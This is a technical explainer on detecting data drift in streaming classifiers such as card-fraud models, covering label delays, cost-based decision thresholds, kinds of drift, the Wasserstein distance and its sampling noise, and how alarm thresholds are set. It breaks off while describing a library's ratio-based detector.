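# Wasserstein Drift Detection for Streaming Classifiers, and When an Alarm Should Change the Decision Threshold

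## How a streaming classifier works and how its data can change

A streaming classifier is a statistical model that sorts cases into classes as they arrive, with no fixed end to the data. Banks use such models to stop fraudulent card payments, and hospitals use them to identify patients at risk. Developers fit the model to past cases, so it works well only as long as new cases resemble the old ones. Over time the data often change, which engineers call drift. For example, shoppers change their habits, criminals change their methods, or a disease becomes more common. To detect drift, engineers usually compare a sample that represents normal data, the reference window, with a recent sample, the current window. If the two differ by more than a set amount, the monitor raises an alarm. One of many statistics that can measure the difference is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance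 that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other.

After an alarm, the operators might refit the model, or they might keep it and change the score at which the system acts. The right choice depends on what has changed.

### From payment to label

When a bank screens card payments, each payment reaches the system as a list of features X, such as the amount and the terminal. The model turns X into a score between 0 and 1. The system acts when the score is above the decision threshold, in this case by flagging the payment. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) describes how this works in practice. One module runs while the payment is in progress and has about a hundred milliseconds, so it relies on simple rules and models that need only the raw transaction. A slower module then re-examines completed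 payments against the card's history. Investigators check its alerts and block the card if they confirm fraud.

The true label Y (fraud or genuine) arrives later. In the system that Nguyen and colleagues measured, the bank had blocked only 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day. Most blocks came within a week to ten days. Weeks later, cardholders reported some frauds that no detector had flagged. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports a longer delay of 12 to 36 months in consumer credit, because lenders must wait for loans to mature.

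Some labels never arrive. A lender does not find out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) covers both delayed and missing labels with one condition. The label of case k is available at time t only if k + Δ ≤ t, where Δ is the delay, and somebody supplies a label for that case. If the delay and the selection are independent of the model and the label, the available labels are only out of date. If the model's decisions determine which labels arrive, the available labels are a biased sample. Random audits are one remedy. In Prati and de Faria's simulated credit stream, the lender learns the outcome of every application it approves and of one in ten it rejects.

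*When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) points out that the usual way of testing streaming classifiers assumes the label arrives immediately after the prediction. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the actual delay between decision and label the blind period. Nobody can measure the classifier's performance directly during this period, which is the main reason for monitoring the inputs.

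### A fraud classifier in numbers

Suppose the bank's scores are calibrated, meaning that among payments with a score of 0.10, one in ten is in fact fraudulent. Suppose also that a missed fraud costs nine times as much as a false flag on a genuine payment. For a payment with fraud probability p, flagging costs 1 − p on average and letting it through costs 9p. Flagging is cheaper when 9p > 1 − p, that is, when p > 0.10. So the bank sets its decision threshold at 0.10. With C_FP for the cost of a false flag and C_FN for the cost of a missed fraud, the general rule is

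C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN),

which *Stream Assembly Is an Uncontrolled Treatment in Streaming Intrusion-Detection Benchmarks* (2026) calls the cost-only form. The fraud rate does not appear in it, because a calibrated score already takes the fraud rate into account.

Let 2% of payments be fraudulent. Out of 100,000 payments, the classifier then produces these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
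|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Genuine | 980 | 97,020 | 98,000 |
| Total | 2,580 | 97,420 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of frauds that the system flags, here 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of genuine payments that it flags, here 1%. The system flags 2.58% of all payments. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are frauds, here 1,600 out of 2,580, or about 62%. The errors cost 980 + 9 × 400 = 4,580 units, against 18,000 if the bank flagged nothing. Accuracy is not very useful when fraud is this rare, because this classifier is right 98.62% of the time and a system that flagged nothing would be right 98% of the time.

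Recall counts only frauds and the false-positive rate counts only genuine payments, so neither depends on how common fraud is. Precision mixes the classes. Writing π for the fraud rate, R for recall and F for the false-positive rate,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

If fraud falls to 1% of payments and the classifier still flags the same share of fraudulent payments and the same share of genuine ones, precision drops to 45%. A team that monitored only precision would look for a fault in the model, although only the fraud rate had changed.

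Recall also has a weakness, because a short window may contain no frauds to count. If payments are independent, a window of 100 holds no fraud with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, about 13%. By Prati and de Faria's formula, the bank needs a window of 228 payments to reduce this to 1%, and a longer one if labels are late. Empty windows are much more common when rare cases arrive in bursts. In their simulation of two rare classes that arrive in bursts and make up about 8% of the stream, roughly 58% of 60-case windows held no case of the class in question, compared with fewer than 1% expected if cases were independent.

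All these measures depend on the decision threshold, unlike discrimination, which is how well the scores rank frauds above genuine payments. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fraud scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine payment. A model can discriminate well and still be badly calibrated. If every score from a calibrated model is halved, the AUC stays the same, but one in five payments that now score 0.10 is fraudulent, and a bank using a threshold of 0.10 misses many payments it should have flagged.

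Recalibration repairs that kind of fault. It remaps the scores to probabilities without changing their order, for instance by fitting a logistic curve to them (Platt scaling). If the ranking has deteriorated, recalibration cannot help, and the bank needs to retrain the classifier on newer data. Recalibration and retraining both normally require recent labels. Prati and de Faria note that a calibration map lags the stream by the label delay, and that if labels arrive sooner for one class than for the other, the map reflects that imbalance.

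### Feature drift, label drift and concept drift

A stream has a joint distribution P(X, Y), the probability of each combination of features and label. It factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X) = P(Y) P(X | Y).

The joint distribution of payments and their labels, fraud or genuine, has two factorisations: the distribution of payments times the probability of each label given the payment, or the overall probability of each label times the distribution of payments with that label. Each kind of drift is a change in one of these factors.

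Feature drift is a change in P(X). For example, if the bank wins many student customers, small online payments become more frequent while each remains as risky as before. Label drift is a change in P(Y), the class frequencies. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a pneumonia classifier trained on X-rays from patients of whom 0.1% had the disease. In January, it classifies 5% of a week's new patients as having pneumonia, and the true rate may be even higher. Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X). For example, if thieves begin to test stolen cards with small grocery purchases, which were almost always genuine, those purchases become more likely to be fraudulent. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019) attributes changes in card payment data to evolving buying habits and fraudsters who adapt.

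Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, call any change in P(X, Y) concept drift, while Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, separate "real drift" in P(Y | X) from "virtual drift" in P(X). The narrower sense, a change in P(Y | X), is the useful one for deciding what to do with a deployed classifier.

The kinds of drift also overlap. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) observe in *Characterizing Concept Drift* that P(Y) cannot change unless P(X) or P(Y | X) changes too. If the students' small online payments are riskier than average, they raise the bank's overall fraud rate even though no type of payment has become riskier.

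Operators without labels can detect only a change in P(X). Solozobov tested this on about 590,000 card transactions, injecting artificial drift and withholding the labels for 30 to 180 days. The combined monitor detected feature drift, alone or mixed with other drift, in every monitoring window. It never detected concept drift that left P(X) unchanged. Monitors can also raise unnecessary alarms, because much feature drift is harmless. For example, a sensitive monitor will respond to an increase in payments of a type that the model already handles well, even though the increase costs the bank nothing.

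### Label drift and the label-shift assumption

Label drift means only that the class frequencies have changed. The label-shift assumption adds that the distribution of inputs within each class, P(X | Y), has stayed the same. For example, fraud becomes more common but looks the same as before.

An example from Webb and colleagues shows label drift without label shift. A factory makes products a and b in equal numbers, and 10% of each are defective. Engineers then improve product a, halving its defect rate to 5%. The overall defect rate falls from 10% to 7.5%, which is label drift. But product a's share of defective items also falls, from a half to a third, so P(X | Y) has changed and the label-shift assumption fails. Because the factory still makes a and b in equal numbers, the input distribution is the same, and a monitor on the inputs can't detect the change, whatever distance it computes.

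Lipton and colleagues show that when the label shift assumption holds, any fixed classifier's outputs keep the same distribution within each class. The bank's recall therefore stays at 80% and its false-positive rate at 1%, whatever happens to the fraud rate. P(Y | X) still changes, just as a cough is stronger evidence of pneumonia during an epidemic. So label shift usually counts as concept drift too, but it is a mild form because it multiplies the odds of fraud by the same factor for every payment. This makes the classifier's probabilities miscalibrated but leaves the ranking of payments unchanged.

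Lipton and colleagues call the assumption strong but reasonable where the class causes the features, as diseases cause symptoms. It is less reasonable for fraud, because a rise in fraud often comes from a new method, which changes both the rate of fraud and what it looks like.

### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

Drift can be abrupt or gradual. A stock-market crash, an example from Webb and colleagues, changes the data almost at once. After an abrupt change, a window of the latest 1,000 payments mixes old and new data until 1,000 new payments have arrived. Gradual drift has no clear date. When banks introduced chip cards, new types of fraud became more common as more customers received the cards, and the drift ended only once everybody had one. A monitor has little to detect on any given day of gradual drift, although the total change over a year may be large.

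Recurring change brings back an old distribution. Shoppers buy differently in December and return to their usual habits in January, and an online store's Cyber Monday figures differ from those of almost every other day. These changes are normal. If the training data covered a full year, it already includes such payments, and the useful response, according to Lu and colleagues, is to find the matching earlier pattern.

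Comparing the wrong periods can still make a seasonal change look like a fault. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Seasonal false alarms in customer churn and decline early-warning systems*, describe this problem in a deployed system that predicted which customers of a business-to-business marketplace were in decline. Its training labels compared each customer's next six months of spending with the previous six. Because those windows cover different parts of the year, a customer whose spending peaked in summer was labeled as declining every autumn. The share of cases labeled as declines ranged from 2.4% for comparisons made in April to 9.3% for those made in October. The system even flagged an account whose spending was at an all-time high. When they compared each period with the same months a year earlier and retrained the model on the new labels, the number of flagged accounts fell from 119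 to 79.

Their system labelled customers and did not monitor drift, but a drift monitor that compares December with November makes the same mistake. *Real-time Drift Detection on Time-series Data* (Ramanan, Tahmasbi and colleagues, 2021) describes the same confusion of drift with seasonal variation in data such as firewall logs. Using the previous December as the reference window avoids this confusion, but it requires an extra year of history, and the comparison also picks up whatever else changed during that year.

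### The alarm threshold and the decision threshold

People who run these systems use "threshold update" for two unrelated operations. One changes the alarm threshold, the value of the drift statistic above which the monitor raises an alarm. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) examines production detectors that use such a threshold and compare incoming data with a reference. In finance, a common alarm threshold is 0.2 for the population stability index, which measures how far a histogram has moved. Some detectors have more than one level. The Drift Detection Method, which Lu and colleagues describe, tracks the classifier's error rate. At a warning level it starts to train a replacement model, and at a higher drift level it switches to the replacement.

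The decision threshold belongs to the classifier, and in the bank's case it is 0.10. If the bank lowers it to 0.05, the classifier immediately starts flagging more payments. Raising the alarm threshold reduces the number of alarms engineers receive but does not affect customers. A false flag is a genuine payment that the classifier stops, and a false alarm is an alarm that the monitor raises when the monitored distribution has not changed.

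Engineers choose an alarm threshold based on how much the drift statistic fluctuates when there is no drift and how many false alarms they can tolerate. The decision threshold follows from the costs of errors, given calibrated scores. As long as the costs stay at nine to one and the scores stay calibrated, 0.10 remains the right decision threshold, however high the drift statistic climbs. An alarm can justify changing the decision threshold only as evidence that the scores are no longer calibrated.

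## What the Wasserstein distance measures, and how much of it is sampling noise

A drift monitor reduces two windows of data to one number and compares it with the alarm threshold. A Wasserstein distance grows as the data shift, but it also depends on the feature's units, a few extreme values and the number of cases in each window. Two samples from the same distribution almost never coincide, so the distance between them is almost always positive even when nothing has changed.

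### The cheapest way to move probability mass

The Wasserstein distance goes back to 1781, when the French mathematician Gaspard Monge asked how to move a pile of earth into a pit of the same volume but a different shape with the least effort (Panaretos and Zemel, 2018, *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances*). Many engineers still call W1 the earth mover's distance. Leonid Kantorovich gave the problem its modern form in 1942, while working on how to allocate resources.

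In drift detection, the pile is the distribution of the reference window, P, and the pit is the distribution of the current window, Q. A transport plan γ(x, y) specifies how much probability mass moves from value x to value y. The plan is valid if the amounts leaving each x add up to P and the amounts arriving at each y add up to Q. Each move costs the mass times the distance it travels, and W1 is the total cost of the cheapest valid plan:

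W1(P, Q) = min over γ of Σ γ(x, y) · |x − y|.

For continuous features, an integral replaces the sum. Like an ordinary distance, the result is the same in both directions, is zero only when the distributions are identical, and is never shortened by going through a third distribution. The 1 in W1 means that each move is weighted by its distance. W2, which is common in mathematics, uses the squared distance and so gives more weight to long moves.

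### Sorted gaps and the area between two curves

For a single numeric feature nobody has to search for the cheapest plan. Paths that cross never save anything, so the smallest reference value goes to the smallest current value, the second smallest to the second smallest, and so on. With two samples of equal size n, as Jang, Won and colleagues (2025), in *On the Information Processing of One-Dimensional Wasserstein Distances with Finite Samples*, set out, W1 is the mean gap between the sorted values:

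W1 = (1/n) Σ |x₍ₖ₎ − y₍ₖ₎|.

Take five payments from the reference window and five from the current one, in euros:

| Rank | Reference | Current | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| 2 | 20 | 24 | 4 |
| 3 | 30 | 33 | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 45 | 5 |
| 5 | 50 | 66 | 16 |

The gaps add up to 30, so W1 = 30/5 = 6 euros.

The same number is the area between the two cumulative distributions. Let F(t) be the share of reference values at or below t, and G(t) the same share for the current window. Then

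W1 = ∫ |F(t) − G(t)| dt.

In the example, F and G differ by 0.2 on the intervals 10 to 12, 20 to 24, 30 to 33, 40 to 45, and 50 to 66, and are equal elsewhere. These intervals have a total length of 30, so the area between the curves is 0.2 × 30 = 6. Wu (2026) proves in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* that the two forms always agree. Both measure the area between the curves, the sorted gaps in horizontal strips and the integral in vertical ones. The integral also works for samples of different sizes, which are normal in monitoring because the reference window is usually much longer than the current one.

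Every payment in the example moved upwards, so W1 equals the rise in the mean, from 30 to 36. If the current payments had been 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60, the mean would have stayed at 30, but W1 would still have been 6 because the values spread out. Given only W1, an engineer cannot tell a general rise from a wider spread and has to look at the two distributions.

### Units and outliers

If the bank starts recording amounts in cents, the W1 in the example rises from 6 to 600. Panaretos and Zemel state that multiplying both samples by a constant multiplies W1 by that constant. A bank that monitors amounts, account ages and distances between terminals therefore cannot use one alarm threshold for the raw distances. The usual remedy is to divide each distance by the standard deviation of its reference window. In the example, the standard deviation is 14.1 euros, so the normalized distance is 6/14.1,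 or about 0.42.

The divisor should come from the reference window alone. If the current window also contributed, a burst of extreme payments would inflate both the distance and the divisor, and the ratio would understate the change. Normalization also fails for a feature that was nearly constant in the reference window, because a tiny change then gives a very large ratio.

A single large value can dominate the distance. In the example, the move from 50 to 66 accounts for 16 of the 30 units. If a misplaced decimal point turned the 66 into 660, W1 would jump from 6 to 124.8 with the other four payments unchanged. This sensitivity is sometimes useful, because very large payments matter to a bank. When it isn't, taking logarithms first reduces it. On the log scale, W1 in the example is 0.17, and the largest payment accounts for a third of the distance instead of more than half.

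### Kolmogorov-Smirnov and the population stability index

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic uses the same two cumulative curves as W1 but records only the largest vertical gap between them, which is 0.2 in the example. The gap would still be 0.2 if the last payment were 660, or if each payment had risen by only ten cents. The statistic measures how much mass has crossed some point on the scale, while W1 also measures how far that mass has moved.

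Unlike W1, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic needs no normalization, because changing a feature's units or taking logarithms doesn't affect it. Without drift, the statistic also has the same distribution for every continuous feature, so one table of critical values works for all of them. W1 has no such table, because its fluctuations depend on the shape of the feature's distribution.

The population stability index compares the histograms of the reference and current windows. It equals Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ/pᵢ), where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of the reference and current windows in bin i. The result can depend heavily on the choice of bins. With cuts at 16, 26, 36 and 46, each bin in the example holds one reference payment and one current payment, so the index is zero. With cuts at 11, 22, 32 and 42, the lowest bin holds no current payment, so the index is infinite unless the software replaces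 the empty share with a small positive one.

A bin-by-bin comparison also ignores where the bins lie. Hung (2026), in *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias*, a paper on comparing political opinions, makes this the main argument for W1, since moving one voter in ten to the neighboring position on a left-right scale should count for less than moving them across the whole scale. To measure how much information this loses, Jang and colleagues trained a small neural network to recover the size of a shift between two simulated sequences of events. The network explained 99% of the variation in the shift when given ten transport costs, and 70% when given ten bin-by-bin values of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a histogram measure similar to the population stability index.

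### The distance between samples when nothing has changed

Suppose both windows come from the same distribution F, so that the true W1 is zero. At any point t, the share of the n reference cases at or below t fluctuates around F(t) with variance F(t)(1 − F(t))/n. The share of the m current cases fluctuates independently with variance F(t)(1 − F(t))/m. The gap between the two shares therefore has mean zero and variance

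F(t)(1 − F(t)) · (1/n + 1/m).

W1 adds up the absolute size of this gap over all t. Positive and negative gaps do not cancel, which is why the total stays above zero. For large samples the gap is approximately normal, and a normal variable with mean zero has an average absolute size of √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. So without drift

E[W1] ≈ 0.80 · √(1/n + 1/m) · ∫ √(F(t)(1 − F(t))) dt.

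For a normal (Gaussian) feature the integral is about 1.61 standard deviations, and the expected distance is about

1.29 · √(1/n + 1/m) standard deviations.

Published theorems support both steps. *Nonparametric Inference Based on Expected Order Statistics* (2026) proves, without assuming normal gaps, that the expected W1 between a sample of size n and the distribution it was drawn from is at most the integral divided by √n. The normal approximation rests on a theorem by del Barrio and colleagues, which *On parameter estimation with the Wasserstein distance* (2017) restates. Under this theorem, √n times the difference between the sample's cumulative curve and the true one converges, as n grows, to a Gaussian process with variance F(1 − F) at each point.

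The formula gives these noise floors for a Gaussian feature:

| Reference window | Current window | Expected W1 with no drift, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.058 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.043 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.018 |

The noise floor depends mostly on the smaller window. If the current window holds 100 payments, making the reference window a hundred times longer lowers the floor only from 0.18 to 0.13.

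Suppose a team sets the alarm threshold at 0.1 standard deviations for every feature. When each window holds 100 payments, the average distance without drift is almost twice the threshold, so most comparisons raise a false alarm. When each holds 10,000, that average is less than a fifth of the threshold, but a real shift of 0.05 standard deviations goes unreported. The average distance without drift is 0.1 at about 330 payments per window and 0.05 at about 1,330. A bank that compares hourly windows may have 10,000 payments at noon and 100 at four in the morning, so a fixed threshold could raise an alarm every night.

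The population stability index has a noise floor too. With B bins and no drift, it averages roughly (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m). For ten bins and 100 cases in each window, that is 0.18, close to the usual threshold of 0.2. This floor shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than the floor of W1 does. In the experiments in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, a ten-bin index raised alarms on 29 of 30 drift-free days at 100 cases a day, but on fewer than two at 200.

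Dividing by the standard deviation makes the W1 floor fairly similar across features without heavy tails. The same calculation gives a constant of 1.09 for a uniform distribution and 1.25 for an exponential one. Panaretos and Zemel note that the noise shrinks as 1/√n only if the integral of √(F(1 − F)) is finite, which requires slightly more than a finite variance. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, show that if the tail is so heavy that only averages of |X|^q with q below 1.5 are finite, the noise shrinks only about as fast as n^(−1/3). Halving it then takes eight times as much data instead of four. The formula also assumes independent cases. If one card makes ten similar payments in a row, the window contains less information than the same number of independent payments would, and the floor is higher.

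Subtracting the noise floor from every measured distance overcorrects when drift is large. Once the gaps between the sorted values all have the same sign, W1 equals the difference between the two means, whose errors cancel, so little upward bias remains to remove. Hung proposes a similar subtraction but presents the result as a description, not as an unbiased estimate of the true distance. Bootstrapping, which resamples each window with replacement to get an uncertainty range, does not remove the bias, because the windows it resamples already differ by chance. In Hung's simulations, the bootstrap distances stayed well above the true value of zero.

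Simulation measures the floor more directly. *No Stream Left Unscathed* (2026), an astronomy paper, uses W1 to find where the pattern of a stream departs from a bell curve. For each sample size, it draws 2,000 samples from a true bell curve, records the distance that 95% of them stay below, and compares real measurements of the same size with that distance. A bank can do the same with its own reference data, for example by shuffling cases between the two windows.

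### Many features at once

A fraud classifier uses dozens of features, and a change may lie in how they combine. W1 extends to this case if |x − y| is replaced by the distance between two whole payments, each a point in a space with one dimension per feature. Sorting no longer finds the optimal plan. *High-Confidence Attack Detection via Wasserstein-Metric Computations* (Li and Martínez, 2020) compares a stored benchmark of sensor errors with a short recent window by solving a linear program with one variable for every pair of benchmark and recent cases. With 10,000 reference payments and 1,000 current ones, that is ten million variables. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues at American Express, 2025) states that the computation needed for an exact solution grows roughly with the cube of the sample size.

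More computing power can solve that problem, but the sampling noise also gets worse as features are added. Fournier and Guillin bound the expected distance between a sample of n cases and the d-dimensional distribution it came from. If the tails are not too heavy, this distance shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/2) for one feature, n^(−1/2) log(1 + n) for two, and n^(−1/d) for three or more. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, explain that the n^(−1/d) rate is exact for data spread continuously over d dimensions, a result that goes back to Richard Dudley.

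Fournier and Guillin give a short argument that no faster rate is possible. They divide the space into about n cubes with sides proportional to n^(−1/d). A sample of n points leaves a large share of the cubes empty, because some points fall in the same cube. Much of the probability in the empty cubes must travel a distance proportional to the cube's side to reach the nearest sample point. In high dimensions, even cubes with tiny volumes have long sides. With 30 features and a million cases, n^(−1/30) is 0.63.

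| Features (d) | Noise left after collecting 100 times more data | Data needed to halve the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4 times as much |
| 3 | 22% | 8 times as much |
| 10 | 63% | 1,024 times as much |
| 30 | 86% | about a billion times as much |

These are worst cases. Weed and Bach show that the rate depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data, which can be much smaller than the number of features. If thirty payment features are all close to functions of four underlying quantities, the noise shrinks roughly as it would with four features. They also show that the noise can shrink quickly while n is small and more slowly later, so a rate measured on small windows may not hold for large ones.

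The n^(−1/d) rate doesn't apply to categorical features, but sampling noise still affects their measured distance. Hung simulated profiles of up to six attributes with three levels each (up to 729 combinations) and drew two groups of 50 to 500 profiles from the same distribution. The measured distance rose as attributes were added, because most combinations were empty in one group or the other and each chance absence counted as a difference.

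#### One distance per feature

Most monitoring teams therefore compute W1 for each feature separately. This requires only sorting, the noise falls as 1/√n, and the result shows which feature moved. But these distances cannot detect a change in the relationship between features. Suppose payment amount and time of day, both normalized and roughly bell-shaped, were uncorrelated in the reference window and now have a correlation of 0.9. Neither feature's own distribution has changed, so both true distances are zero, although late payments are now nearly always large. Monitoring features separately also adds a chance of a false alarm for each feature.

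#### Sliced distance

The sliced Wasserstein distance applies the one-dimensional calculation to combinations of features. It picks a random set of feature weights, called a direction, uses them to turn each payment into one number, and computes W1 between the two sets of numbers. It then averages the results over many directions. *Central limit theorem for the Sliced 1-Wasserstein distance* (2022) expresses the sliced distance as the area between two cumulative curves, averaged over all directions. In the example of amount and time of day, the sliced distance is about 0.25, because the weighted sum of the two features now varies more and their weighted difference varies less. *Statistical inference with regularized optimal transport* (2022) proves that the error of the sliced distance shrinks as 1/√n in any number of dimensions.

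The sliced distance is a weaker signal when only a few features change. If one feature out of 100 shifts by a full standard deviation, a random direction gives that feature a weight of only about 0.08 on average, so the sliced distance is about 0.08. This is barely above the noise floor of 0.058 for two windows of 1,000, whereas the feature's own W1 would be 1. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a study of drift at the online retailer Trendyol, also reports that as the number of features grows, more random directions miss a change confined to a few of them. Its sliced monitor, with a fixed alarm threshold of 0.05, also failed to hold the intended false-alarm rate in 60 trials without drift.

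The max-sliced distance uses the direction with the largest distance instead of averaging over directions. It detects concentrated changes more readily, and its error also shrinks as 1/√n. But searching for the largest distance also picks out the direction where chance differences are largest, so the noise floor is higher than that of the average.

### Distances between class frequencies

W1 can also compare the distribution of labels in two windows, given a distance between each pair of classes. The simplest choice is 0 between a class and itself and 1 between any two different classes. W1 is then the smallest share of cases that must change class to make the two distributions match. This is the total variation distance, ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|, where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of class i in the two windows. With two classes, it is the absolute change in the rate of either one.

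If fraud rises from 2% to 5% of payments, W1 on the labels is 0.03, the same as if it rises from 50% to 53%. But the odds of fraud rise by a factor of 2.6 in the first case, from 0.0204 to 0.0526, and by a factor of only 1.13 in the second. Under the label-shift assumption, this factor, rather than W1, determines how far the classifier's scores are out of calibration. For rare classes, a team should therefore look at the ratio of the odds as well as the distance.

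The noise floor also differs. With feature values of 0 and 1, the earlier formula gives an expected distance of 0.80 · √(π(1 − π)) · √(1/n + 1/m), where π is the fraud rate. At 2% fraud and 1,000 payments in each window, this is 0.005, so a change of 0.03 is six times the floor. An alarm threshold of 0.05, which is too low for a bell-shaped feature at this window size, would miss this change.

Because labels arrive late, the monitor often has only the classifier's decisions. The bank's classifier has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. When fraud rises from 2% to 5% and looks the same as before, the share of flagged payments rises from 2.58% to 4.95%, and W1 on the flags is 0.024. This distance is the change in the fraud rate times the difference between recall and the false-positive rate, here 0.79, so a weaker classifier makes it smaller.

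Some classes have an order, such as alerts that investigators grade as low, medium or high risk. If five alerts in a hundred move from low to medium, the total variation distance is 0.05, and it is the same if they move from low to high. With a cost of one per step, W1 is 0.05 in the first case and 0.10 in the second. The bank could also set the costs in money, for example if a high-risk alert takes ten times as long to investigate as a medium one. Hung's condition is that the distances must mean something in the application. Software that treats merchant category codes as numbers violates it, because it places grocery stores (5411) and restaurants (5812) a meaningless 401 units apart. The 0/1 cost is the safe choice for categories without an order.

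### When a small distance limits the damage

Operators care about the distance mainly because they want to know how much worse the classifier has become. W1 offers a partial answer through a theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein:

W1(P, Q) = max over f of |average of f under P − average of f under Q|,

where f ranges over all functions that change by at most one unit per unit of distance. Mathematicians call these functions 1-Lipschitz. The function f(x) = x is one of them, so W1 is never smaller than the difference between the means.

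Now let r(x) be the classifier's average loss on payments with features x. If r changes by at most L per unit of distance, the theorem gives

|change in average loss| ≤ L · W1(P, Q).

The bound requires r to be the same function in both windows, which holds if the classifier is fixed and P(Y | X) has not changed. It therefore covers feature drift without concept drift.

Even then the bound can be too loose to be useful. Squared error is the average of (score − label)², where the label is 1 for fraud. For calibrated scores s, the average loss at a given score is s(1 − s), which changes by at most one unit per unit of score. If the score depends only on the amount and rises by at most 0.2 per standard deviation of the amount, a W1 of 0.1 guarantees that the squared error changes by no more than 0.02. But a model that gave every payment a score of 0.02 would have a squared error of only 0.0196,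 so the classifier's error could more than double and still be within the bound.

With several features, the bound requires the distance between the joint distributions, which is the hardest to estimate. This distance can be large even when the distance for each feature is small, as the example of amount and time of day shows. The sliced distance cannot replace it, because averaging over directions makes the sliced distance smaller. A team can avoid estimating the joint distance by measuring W1 on the scores, which are one-dimensional, but the bound then requires the fraud rate at each score to stay the same, and label drift alone is enough to change it.

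#### Why a decision threshold breaks the bound

The bank flags every payment that scores above 0.10, so a tiny change in score can reverse a decision. Suppose 3% of all payments move from a score of 0.095 to 0.105. W1 on the scores is 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003, far below any practical alarm threshold, yet the share of flagged payments rises from 2.58% to 5.58%. If instead 2% of payments move from 0.50 to 0.90, no decision changes, but W1 is 0.008, more than 25 times as large.

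The loss jumps at the decision threshold, so no finite L satisfies the theorem's condition. With the error rate as the loss, a payment scored just below 0.10 goes through and is an error with probability about 0.10, while one scored just above 0.10 is flagged and is an error with probability about 0.90. Classifiers built from decision trees add further jumps because their scores are step functions of the features.

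There is one exception for the bank's costs. The bank chose a threshold of 0.10 because flagging a payment and letting it through cost the same on average at that fraud probability, so the average cost has no jump there if the scores are calibrated. The jump returns after label drift, when the operators most need a guarantee. If fraud rises to 5%, a payment with a score of 0.10 is fraudulent with probability 0.22, so letting it through costs 2.0 on average and flagging it costs 0.78.

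### Why the inputs alone cannot reveal concept drift

A monitor of the inputs cannot check whether P(Y | X) stays the same. In the earlier example, thieves test stolen cards with small grocery purchases. Suppose such purchases make up 5% of the bank's payments and all score well below 0.10. The fraudulent share of them then rises from 0.1% to 10%, while the number of these purchases and their features stay the same. The classifier now misses 495 more frauds per 100,000 payments. At nine units each, they add 4,455 to the earlier cost of 4,580, nearly doubling it, yet the true W1 is zero on every feature and on all of them together.

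A better statistic or a larger window would not help the monitor detect concept drift that leaves P(X) unchanged. The monitor's statistic depends only on the inputs, so its distribution also stays the same, and an alarm is exactly as likely as it would be if nothing had changed. Adding the classifier's scores and flags would not help either, because a fixed classifier computes them from the same inputs. This is why Solozobov's monitor never detected this kind of drift.

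Under concept drift, as Hinder and colleagues describe it, the label depends on when a case arrives, even among cases with the same features. Detecting that dependence requires labels from different times.

A new type of fraud often changes the inputs as well, for example by adding a burst of purchases at unusual hours. W1 may then rise well above its noise floor. But a harmless promotion by a supermarket chain could produce the same rise, and the bank needs labels, from investigators or random audits, to find out which has happened.

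## How alarm thresholds are set and what guarantees they carry

An alarm threshold must be above the noise floor, and the gap between them determines how often the monitor raises a false alarm. Some thresholds are set by convention, and others come with a proven guarantee. Depending on the method, the guarantee bounds the false-alarm rate of a single comparison, the average time to the first false alarm, or the probability of ever raising one. These guarantees differ greatly for a monitor that runs for years.

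### Thresholds for a single comparison

#### A fixed cut-off

The simplest approach is to use one threshold for every feature and window size. For the population stability index, many teams read 0.10 as a moderate change and 0.25 as a significant one. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) explains that these cut-offs match no particular error rate. For categorical data without drift, the index multiplied by nm/(n + m) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, where n and m are the window sizes. With ten categories, a 5% false alarm rate therefore requires a threshold of 0.338 for windows of 100 cases and 0.034 for windows of 1,000. A cut-off of 0.10 raises a false alarm in about 83% of comparisons at 100 cases per window and almost never at 1,000.

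W1 has no such formula, so the false-alarm rate of a fixed W1 cut-off is unknown until someone measures it on drift-free data at the window size in use.

#### A ratio to the training-versus-validation distance

The DriftWasserstein detector in DataEval, a Python library, adapts the threshold to each feature. It requires a training set and a validation set from the same distribution, and stores each feature's W1 between them as a baseline. It divides the W1 between the training set and the current data by this baseline and, by default, declares drift if the ratio exceeds 1.4 for any feature. The division cancels the feature's units and most of the effect of its distribution's shape.

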